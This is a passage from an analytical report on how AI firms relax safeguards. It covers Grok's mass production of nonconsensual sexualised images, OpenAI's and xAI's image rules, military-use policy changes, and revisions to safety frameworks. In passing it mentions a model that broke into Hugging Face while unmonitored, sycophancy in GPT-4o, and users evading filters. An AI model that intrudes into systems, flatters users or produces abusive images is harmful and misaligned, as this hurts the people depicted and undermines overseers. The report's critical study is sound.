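| Outside testers' prompts, filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
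| Outside testers' prompts, filters and model refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Real-world scenarios, filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Real-world scenarios, filters and model refusals | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On the testers' prompts, the model's refusals reduced failures by 1.6 percentage points and raised wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. If harmful and acceptable requests were equally common, the refusals would be worthwhile whenever a harmful image does more than about five times the damage of a wrongful refusal. A sexual deepfake of a classmate easily meets that condition, but a tasteless cartoon may not. In real use, acceptable requests are far more common, so a harmful image would have to do even more damage to justify the refusals.

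The 6.8% comes from prompts chosen to cover risky subjects, so it isn't the failure rate for all ChatGPT images. For erotic content, the full system failed on about eight of 364 prompts from people (2.1%).

OpenAI was more cautious about children. It built a classifier to judge whether an uploaded photo showed a realistic child, and tuned it to label uncertain cases as children. In tests, it correctly identified 97% of the photos of children. One in five of the images it labelled as children showed something else, presumably often a young-looking adult. OpenAI accepted these errors, which stopped some adults from editing their own photos, to protect more children.

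The first release was very large. UTS repeated a claim that a million new users joined ChatGPT in one hour. OpenAI relied on tests and blocks instead of a small first stage, and said it would monitor how people used the feature and adjust the rules. The system card was published on launch day, so it can't include the results of that monitoring. There seems to be no public count of how many people opted out or how often ChatGPT sexualised a real person's photo.

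OpenAI has kept the same basic approach in its newer image systems. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes checks on the request, any uploaded image and the finished picture, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says the latest version builds on these checks.

### Sora 2 and the default for people who never agreed

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model that makes videos with sound, and a social app for sharing them. People in the United States and Canada could join the app by invitation. The rules for depicting living people were stricter than those for ChatGPT images. Someone could appear in a video only after recording themselves for a feature called cameo and choosing who could use their likeness.

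OpenAI was looser about everyone else, allowing videos of dead historical figures and letting copyrighted characters appear unless their owners objected. In its *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI promised to keep learning from how people used the model and to refine it.

OpenAI soon had to tighten its rules. Familiar cartoon characters filled the app within days, and on 3 October Sam Altman wrote on his blog that rights holders would get more detailed control, closer to the opt-in rule for living people. On 16 October, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones, and it let representatives of other recently deceased people request the same for them. On 20 October, in a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards because some videos had used Cranston's voice and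 likeness without his consent.

OpenAI had to change its rules to stop the King videos, which the rules had permitted. The rules already forbade the Cranston videos, but the filters failed to block them. An opt-in rule protects a person only if the system recognises them from a description that doesn't name them.

Both complainants also had lawyers and a famous name. A family that finds a video of a grandfather who wasn't famous would have a harder time getting OpenAI's attention. None of the changes could remove videos that people had already copied to other sites.

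### Grok and the photographs on X

xAI already had a permissive image generator when OpenAI changed its rules in March 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that this competition might have put pressure on OpenAI. xAI later added a "spicy mode" for sexual content.

In late 2025, the social network X, which xAI owned, added Grok's editing tools to its service. The feature reached users on 29 December, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a stranger could now take a photo from someone's post, sexualise it and circulate the result on the same network.

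Two days later, Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok's account on X posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children, and its account posted the results publicly.

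Several sources estimated how many of the images were sexual, including the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit; AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026); and a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin whose work The Guardian reported.

| Source | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and people checked a selection | 41%, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women |
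| CCDH | AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 random images out of 4.6 million | 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children |
| AI Forensics | Analysis of over 20,000 images and 50,000 requests | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people looked like women |
| Trinity researcher | Reading of about 500 posts | Nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors |

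The first three findings agree better than they seem to. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and it counted anyone in swimwear. For images showing women in minimal clothing, 81% of AI Forensics' 53% is 43%, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found.

The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, and each represents about 231 images in the estimated total. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging ages from pictures could put it outside that range.

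None of the three large counts shows how many people had consented. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH didn't examine the original photos or the requests, so its total may include images of invented people and users' edits of their own pictures. The Trinity researcher did read requests, but that three-quarters figure may not hold for CCDH's 3 million because the two sets of posts were chosen differently.

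Even if only a tenth of the 1.8 million images showed real women who hadn't consented, that would be 180,000 images in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes had 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

### Restrictions that left gaps

Outsiders noticed the problem almost at once. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that on 31 December the detection company Copyleaks was already seeing about one nonconsensual sexualised image per minute in the stream it observed. That was reason enough to stop, and the true rate was far higher.

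X first acted on 8 January, when it limited Grok's image creation on the network to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but it didn't protect anyone from paying users because it didn't restrict what they could do to a photo.

On 14 January, X said that nobody could use Grok's account on the platform to put real people in revealing clothing. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that the companies also blocked the feature in places where it was illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly stopped producing bikini pictures but still made some pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

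The restrictions also covered less than the announcement suggested. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) reported that xAI said the restrictions applied to all Grok users. A week later, people could still make sexual images in private on Grok's separate app and website. Private images can do less immediate damage than ones posted under a woman's own photo, but the user can still post them later.

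The gaps lasted for months. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that still found such images in June. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok sexualised people even when users stated that the subjects hadn't consented, which isn't a hard case for a filter to catch.

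Stopping new images didn't remove the old ones either. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that Grok sexualised a photo of her and removed her hijab. Her complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), says that after she reported the images they were "just hidden from Plaintiff's view" while everyone else could still see them. If this unproven claim is true, the reporting system also made the harm harder to measure, because someone who can no longer see an image has little reason to report it again.

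X could have reversed the change simply by switching off image editing completely until it had working blocks. Honest users would have lost a feature that was only days old. Eight days passed between Copyleaks' warning and the paywall. At an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, the exposure formula used earlier for rollbacks gives about 1.6 million such images over that period.

### What regulators and courts have done

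Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the company could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. The investigation therefore covers the network where people shared the images but seems to leave out the separate app, where the restrictions were weakest.

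Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts in February and March. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints about that content. As of that update, nine months after the case began, Ofcom had made no provisional finding on whether X broke the law.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a risk, and that one rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new law more than enforcement of the existing one.

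In the United States, Minnesota banned such tools on 1 August, and xAI failed to block the law, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, xAI's parent company since February, over Grok. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over the chatbot. Both states say that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was unlawful. Virginia alleges that the defendants "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win new users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

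Women depicted in the images have brought a proposed class action in California, and a federal judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Separately, a Wyoming woman has joined a lawsuit alleging that Grok turned a photo from her childhood into thousands of abusive images (Mullick, 2026, *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*). The reported rulings so far concern procedure rather than the truth of the allegations.

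xAI has put the responsibility on users. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to sexualise images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. After the states sued, X's safety team said that people had deliberately got around the safeguards. Some surely did. But that explanation fits early January badly, when Grok's public account was answering plain requests to undress people.

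### The releases compared

| | ChatGPT images | Sora 2 | Grok's editing on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing beforehand | Outside and automated tests, with published scores | Published a safety document at launch | No assessment of Grok in X's annual risk reports |
| First release | Very large, with many blocks | By invitation in two countries | Very large, with few effective blocks |
| People who never agreed | Opt-out for public figures, blocks on sexual deepfakes and on edits of children's photos | Opt-in for living people, but not at first for the dead or for characters | A ban on paper |
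| First known warning | No published data on misuse | Within days | Two days after launch |
| Reversal | None of the main rules | Promised new character controls after 3 days, paused King videos after 16 | Paywall after 10 days, clothing limits after 16, with gaps for months |

OpenAI took as long to pause the King videos as X took to restrict revealing clothing, but X's delay did more harm because its system had allowed much more from the first day.

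Staffing probably mattered as well, since Grok's safety team seems to have been too small to read all the reports when many arrived in one day. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that for most of 2025 only two or three people worked on preventing major harms at Grok, which had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

The comparison unfairly favours OpenAI in one way. Grok posted its images in public, so researchers could sample thousands of them, while ChatGPT shows its images in private chats. The lack of a similar scandal is some evidence that OpenAI's blocks worked, but only OpenAI has the data to show how often they failed. Outsiders cannot know whether xAI missed the danger or accepted it unless xAI releases any tests it ran before 29 December.

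The necessary technology existed. OpenAI's classifier of March 2025 recognised 99% of the test images that showed a realistic person. Suppose all 1.8 million sexualised images of women had started from real photos, and X had used an equally accurate classifier to refuse to put anyone in such photos into revealing clothing. About 18,000 images would have got through, which is 99% fewer but still a terrible number. Photos on X may also be harder to judge than OpenAI's test images.

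### Creative freedom and the person in the picture

Jang's argument that users should decide what to create is strong when a picture affects only the user or merely offends someone's taste. If a company refuses to draw a rude cartoon of a cat, it replaces the user's judgment with its own and prevents almost no harm.

The argument is much weaker when the picture shows someone else. If a man asks Grok to undress a colleague in a picture, he gets any benefit and she bears the harm. His freedom is a reason to weigh the burden of refusing him, which the threshold rule counts as C_block, but it doesn't entitle him to accept the harm of a wrongly allowed image, C_miss, on her behalf.

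She also has little influence over the company. She has no subscription to cancel, and the user who asked for the image may rate it highly. A company that relied on user feedback could therefore count an image that humiliated her as a success, much as OpenAI's thumbs-up data favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o. To measure this kind of harm, the company needs a way for people without accounts to report images, and it should publish how long it takes to remove them.

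Requiring consent for every image of a real person would block much political satire, since few presidents would approve a cartoon that mocks them. But a company can require consent only for sexualised images of real people, which satirists don't need. OpenAI's March 2025 rules came close to this, though they banned erotic images altogether.

Musk made a similar distinction on 14 January, when he wrote that Grok was supposed to allow some nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". The distinction is sensible because an imaginary person can't be humiliated. But xAI had to enforce it on a network full of photographs of real people, and its system often failed to.

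Such a rule inconveniences honest users. A woman who wants to see how a swimsuit would look on her might get a refusal, because the system can't tell that she is the person in the photo. Sora's cameo feature suggests a solution, letting people prove that they are the person in the picture. Until a company builds that, she loses a convenience but can still try on the swimsuit in a shop.

Another defence is that anyone could already get these images from other tools. A similar argument helped justify letting Fable 5.1 search source code, since a second tool that finds a software flaw adds little risk once attackers know about it. The argument doesn't carry over to photographs, because every new sexualised image can harm another person. Other tools also rarely put the image under the woman's own post, where her friends and employer would see it.

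## Changing usage policies and safety frameworks

xAI had to change its software to stop Grok undressing people, but a company can relax a written rule by editing a web page. Companies write usage policies for their customers, behaviour guidelines for their models and safety frameworks for themselves, and they have loosened all three.

### How written rules work

A usage policy works only through people, unlike a filter, which checks every request automatically. Customers accept the policy as part of a contract, so the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. The company also risks embarrassment if a journalist finds it selling something it has publicly banned.

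All of this depends on whether the policies are enforced. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reports that in 2023 OpenAI wouldn't say whether it would enforce its ban on military use. Custom chatbots on its site suggested that US military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. Deleting an unenforced ban may change little at first, but it matters more later, when the company can sign a defence contract that the old text ruled out.

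Enforcement is hardest for open-weight models. Meta banned military use of its Llama models, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers with military links had built a tool on one of them. Because they had downloaded the model, Meta could not cut off their access by closing an account.

Relaxing a written rule is harder to monitor than relaxing a filter. A company can test a filter before and after a change and count what each version lets through, but rewording a rule produces no such counts. The new rule also usually applies to every customer at once. To stage the change, a company could approve a few contracts under the new rule and review them before signing more.

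### Four companies and the military

| Company and date | Earlier rule | New rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No using the service to harm people, for example to "develop or use weapons" | Clarity, and room for some national security work |
| Meta, November 2024 | No military, warfare or espionage uses of Llama | The same ban, with an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors | Helping the United States and its allies stay ahead in AI |
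| Google, February 2025 | A list of applications it wouldn't pursue, including weapons and some surveillance | No list, but a promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Unchanged, although the US Defense Department wanted to allow any lawful use | Unreliable AI in weapons, and the threat of surveillance to democracy |

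OpenAI changed its policy on 10 January 2024 without announcing it. It first told The Intercept that it had rewritten the whole policy to make it easier to remember and apply. It then said it also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as security tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it had been unclear whether the old ban on military use allowed such projects.

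That is a good reason to permit defensive security work, but a one-line exception would have been enough, and OpenAI removed the whole ban. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written about these risks with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasized legality over safety, and much of what armies do is legal. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, thought a ban limited to weapons could leave OpenAI free to support the command systems around them. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

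Meta's exception resembles an access tier because Meta kept the ban for everyone else. Google went further and dropped its list of excluded applications. In December 2025, the Defense Department made Google's Gemini available to its staff.

Anthropic already supplied the Defense Department and supported most military uses of Claude. It refused to give up its last two restrictions, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which can also make it lose business with military contractors, and Anthropic went to court. Within hours of the president's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said kept limits on the same two uses.

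The department had a reasonable concern. Officers planning an operation don't want a supplier to decide halfway through that its terms forbid the next step, and voters can't remove a supplier's chief executive. But the department could have dealt with this by buying from someone else. The supply-chain label went much further, and it showed other suppliers that they could lose more than one contract for keeping a written limit.

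Terms that allow "any lawful use" also change when the law changes. If Congress or a court permits a new kind of surveillance, the supplier's terms then permit it too, without any decision by the supplier.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

A safety framework is a company's own statement of which safeguards a model needs before the company trains or releases it. Companies usually name a dangerous capability, test models for it and specify what they will do if a model has it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company can't release a model that reaches the "High" level for a capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

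In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust these requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said in the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

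The clause fits the threshold rule, because C_miss falls once attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

As with the jailbreak severity scale, this reasoning becomes a problem when several companies use it. Suppose the first company to release a dangerous model without safeguards adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a disaster. Four others then relax their safeguards, and each adds only 0.2 points because attackers already have the first model. Each of the four can argue that its own change hardly matters, but together they raise the added risk from 1 point to 1.8.

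Google DeepMind's framework changed in a similar way in 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the new version lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. It said it would handle the subject through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. After this change, no result from a persuasion test could delay a release under the framework. About a year later, OpenAI returned to the subject in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets new laws in California and the European Union and covers "harmful manipulation".

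By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought it no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. It then required monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

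On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was therefore rewriting its rules just as the strictest ones began to apply. The changes it announced that summer mainly tightened those rules, and by late September it was still working on a framework for the safety cases it wants before training continues.

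### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised the original as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what competitors did.

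Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, ended that. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic introduced Version 3.0 in the same week that it refused to loosen its terms for the Defense Department.

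Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, including that its thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that they are clearly safe, but passing doesn't prove that they are dangerous. Slower laboratory studies don't settle the question, because a stronger model is released before they finish.

Another reason is that a single company may be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible". Governments had also shown less interest in safety rules than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic could have defined the later safety levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

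The new version also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

In an appendix, Anthropic retains two promises to delay development or release, both of which depend on its competitors' position. They apply to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

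Both conditions are hard to meet. Leading companies are often only months apart, so Anthropic will rarely be sure that it is far ahead. One careless competitor is also enough to release Anthropic from the second promise.

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February, tightening some requirements and loosening others. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it reduced the minimum audience for fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 employees, but it also promised to disclose when it redacts the public version.

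The July revision also settled an unclear case in the threshold for automated research. Suppose AI tools double the pace of progress while a chip shortage halves it, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to apply when overall progress accelerates. But if the shortage ended, progress could double quickly, and the stronger safeguards might not be ready.

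The policy seems to have started constraining Anthropic in November. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up.

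The pause is evidence against the view that Anthropic gave up its broad promise so that it would never have to stop. But since April the RSP has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause when no commitment requires it, and Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to agree that voluntary restraint isn't enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would bind both Anthropic and its competitors, requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development.

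### Do rules follow the evidence or give way to pressure?

Companies wrote their first safety frameworks for models that didn't exist yet, so some of the rules were bound to be wrong. Anthropic's first RSP required a full round of tests every three months. The company once finished three days late and found that the schedule favored frequent testing over careful testing, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. It had also treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards, but later concluded that early levels of this ability weren't dangerous enough to need them. Continuing to follow a rule that is known not to work wastes effort that could go toward reducing a real risk.

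*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, makes a related argument for the February rewrite. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain promises it won't keep. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own safety frameworks.

The opposing case is that a safety rule is most useful when it is hard to obey. Karnofsky (2026) helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and defends the new version. He explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they were partly meant to force companies to work urgently on safeguards, because a company without safeguards would have to hold back its model. But if staff expect the company to change a rule rather than delay a model, the rule no longer gives them a reason to hurry.

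The timing of some changes supports this concern. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer had to protect them against sophisticated insiders. It first put the wider set of safeguards into effect that same month. Its reason for narrowing the standard was plausible, since someone who wants help with a biological weapon is more likely to get it through a jailbreak than by having an employee steal the model. But the same reason applied six weeks earlier, when Anthropic published the previous version without this change.

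The timing of a rule change can't prove a bad motive on its own. People examine a rule most closely just before they have to follow it, so honest corrections tend to come at the same time as changes made for convenience. Outsiders could tell the two apart more easily if the company had written down, well before the rule applied, what evidence would justify changing it, much as a rollback criterion states in advance what evidence would justify restoring a safeguard.

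Who approves the change also matters. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP propose it, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has some distance from the company's daily business, but no one outside Anthropic's own structure has to agree.

### What companies leave out when they describe their changes

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much readers can learn about a revision to a company's safety framework from the company's own description of it. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published at least two versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through their twelve revisions.

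Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what it disclosed or what followed from a test result. For each one, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's changelog or announcement would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. In the other eight, readers couldn't fully identify 64% of the 392 material changes. That includes 34% for which the company named the general subject but not what happened to the commitment, and 30% that it didn't mention at all:

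| Revision | Material changes | Not fully identifiable | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first version to second | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
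| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Some of the missing changes are important. In its first RSP, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards fell behind. In the second version, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Zhu found no mention of the difference in Anthropic's account. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it listed twelve changes, including the clause about rivals. The list omitted a footnote under which models adapted from a less dangerous one ordinarily don't need additional safety measures.

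Google DeepMind said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. One level previously described AI research speeding up substantially, for instance to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version compares the pace of research only with "historical rates", so it is harder to tell when a model has reached the level.

Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 entirely new commitments lowers that share to just under half of all material changes. Because companies added new commitments while loosening old ones, saying whether a framework became weaker overall requires judging each commitment.

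Companies also described weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. Readers couldn't fully identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. But companies completely omitted almost the same share of each, about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, so they don't seem to have hidden weakenings more often. Zhu stresses that none of this shows intent, since changelog writers may just be proud of what they added.

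The numbers depend on how finely someone divides a document. If readers only need to know that something in a section changed in a particular way, the share they would miss falls from 64% to 49%. The coding is also a weakness, because a Claude model did the first pass under Zhu's rules, so Anthropic's AI helped to judge Anthropic's own policy. Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. When two more Claude models classified a sample, they agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material. Their agreement on whether the company had announced it was much lower, below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

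The main finding probably holds despite these problems, because the two models' estimates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The small differences between companies are less reliable.

The best account Zhu found was a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu traced one of the five revisions and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's prose summaries left two of them unclear. But a redline doesn't show which edits matter, and after a complete rewrite nearly every line would be marked. For version 3.0, a plain list of the 86 material changes would have been more useful. At 20 minutes per change, writing it would have taken about 29 hours.

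### OpenAI's move from detailed rules to judgement

Zhu's method needs sentences to compare, but some companies are replacing detailed rules with general principles. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI bases its Model Spec on faithfulness to human intent. A user's instructions are normally the best evidence of what the user wants, but the model is supposed to look for the purpose behind them. OpenAI still sets firm boundaries and expects models to accept human oversight. It argues that more capable models will meet situations no rule anticipated, and is exploring ways to train them to understand why the principles matter.

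A rule against stating medicine doses would stop a model from helping a nurse check a prescription. A model that understands the rule's purpose could help the nurse and still decline to help someone plan an overdose. The reasoning behind safe completions is similar.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a judgement as easily as a rule. If a rule forbids stating doses, anyone who gets a dose from the model knows something went wrong. But if the model has to weigh harm against human agency, the same answer could be a mistake or what OpenAI intended.

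A model's behavior can also change while the written value stays the same. OpenAI could retrain a model to give human agency slightly more weight, and the model might then answer thousands of questions it used to refuse. Even a perfect redline of the Model Spec would not show this change. The earlier guidance on self-harm, by contrast, was specific enough for the Raines to quote three versions of it in their lawsuit.

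OpenAI could make up for this by publishing a fixed set of borderline requests and each new model's answers to them. If GPT-6.2 declined 40 of 200 such requests and its successor declined 15, readers could examine the 25 that changed and decide whether they agreed with the new answers.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, within 30 days of making a material modification, to publish the new version with a justification. As Zhu points out, the law doesn't define a material modification, so the company must first decide whether a change qualifies. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, which includes failing to follow its own framework.

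New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework. Legislators amended it to closely follow California's law, including its rules on material changes, so a company that complies in California should need to do little more to comply in New York.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to reassess their safety framework at least once a year and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. Each update needs a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

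None of these rules clearly requires a company to list every commitment it has weakened. A company could give both a description and a reason just by writing that it had made its safeguard requirements more flexible in response to new research. Zhu found that readers couldn't fully identify 60% of the changes in three revisions made before California's law took effect and 67% in five made after it, but eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect.

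The laws also may not cover the documents that contain the most ambitious promises. Anthropic says that the RSP isn't designed to cover every legal requirement, and it uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law. OpenAI makes a similar division, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the Preparedness Framework as the place where the company goes beyond what the law requires. If regulators look only at the compliance documents, a company can loosen a voluntary promise without having to justify the change to them.

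A company could reasonably object that strict duties on voluntary promises would discourage it from making any. That is a good reason not to fine companies for changing such promises, but publishing an accurate list of the changes would take very little work.

### What a public record of a relaxation should contain

A useful record would let an outsider see what changed, judge the reason and check later whether it worked. For the chatbot that starts to discuss doses of sleeping pills, it might look like this, with invented figures:

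| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Old rule | The chatbot refuses all questions about doses of sleeping pills |
| New rule | It gives standard doses and warns about dangerous ones |
| Direction | Looser |
| Who is affected | Adults in all countries, from 1 March |
| Reason and evidence | Pharmacists read 400 refused requests and thought 370 deserved an answer |
| Other changes at the same time | None to the model or to other filters |
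| Who approved it | The head of safety, after one adviser objected because of long conversations |
| Harm before the change | Two dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations about medicines |
| Rollback criterion | Three confirmed dangerous answers in any seven days |
| Next report | 1 June, with the same measurements |

The direction of a change should have its own line because companies tend to describe it vaguely. A company that has to choose between "looser" and "stricter" can't call a change "sharpened". If a change loosens some rules and tightens others, the company should split it into two entries.

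The record should also cover changes to filters and access tiers, even when no written rule has changed. Anthropic's update to Fable 5's biology filter would have needed an entry giving the false-negative rate before and after the update. For a military contract, the company might have to withhold the customer's name and the task, but it could still publish which of its ordinary restrictions don't apply.

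Some details, such as a classifier's exact cut-off or the wording of requests it misses, should stay private because publishing them would help attackers. The company could share them with an outside reviewer and publish only the reviewer's conclusion.

Publishing a change before it takes effect is better than publishing it within 30 days afterwards, because a customer or researcher might notice a problem in time. The RSP requires Anthropic to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, which is sooner than California's law requires but still lets Anthropic give no advance notice. Urgent restrictions shouldn't have to wait, but a relaxation rarely needs to take effect the day it is published.

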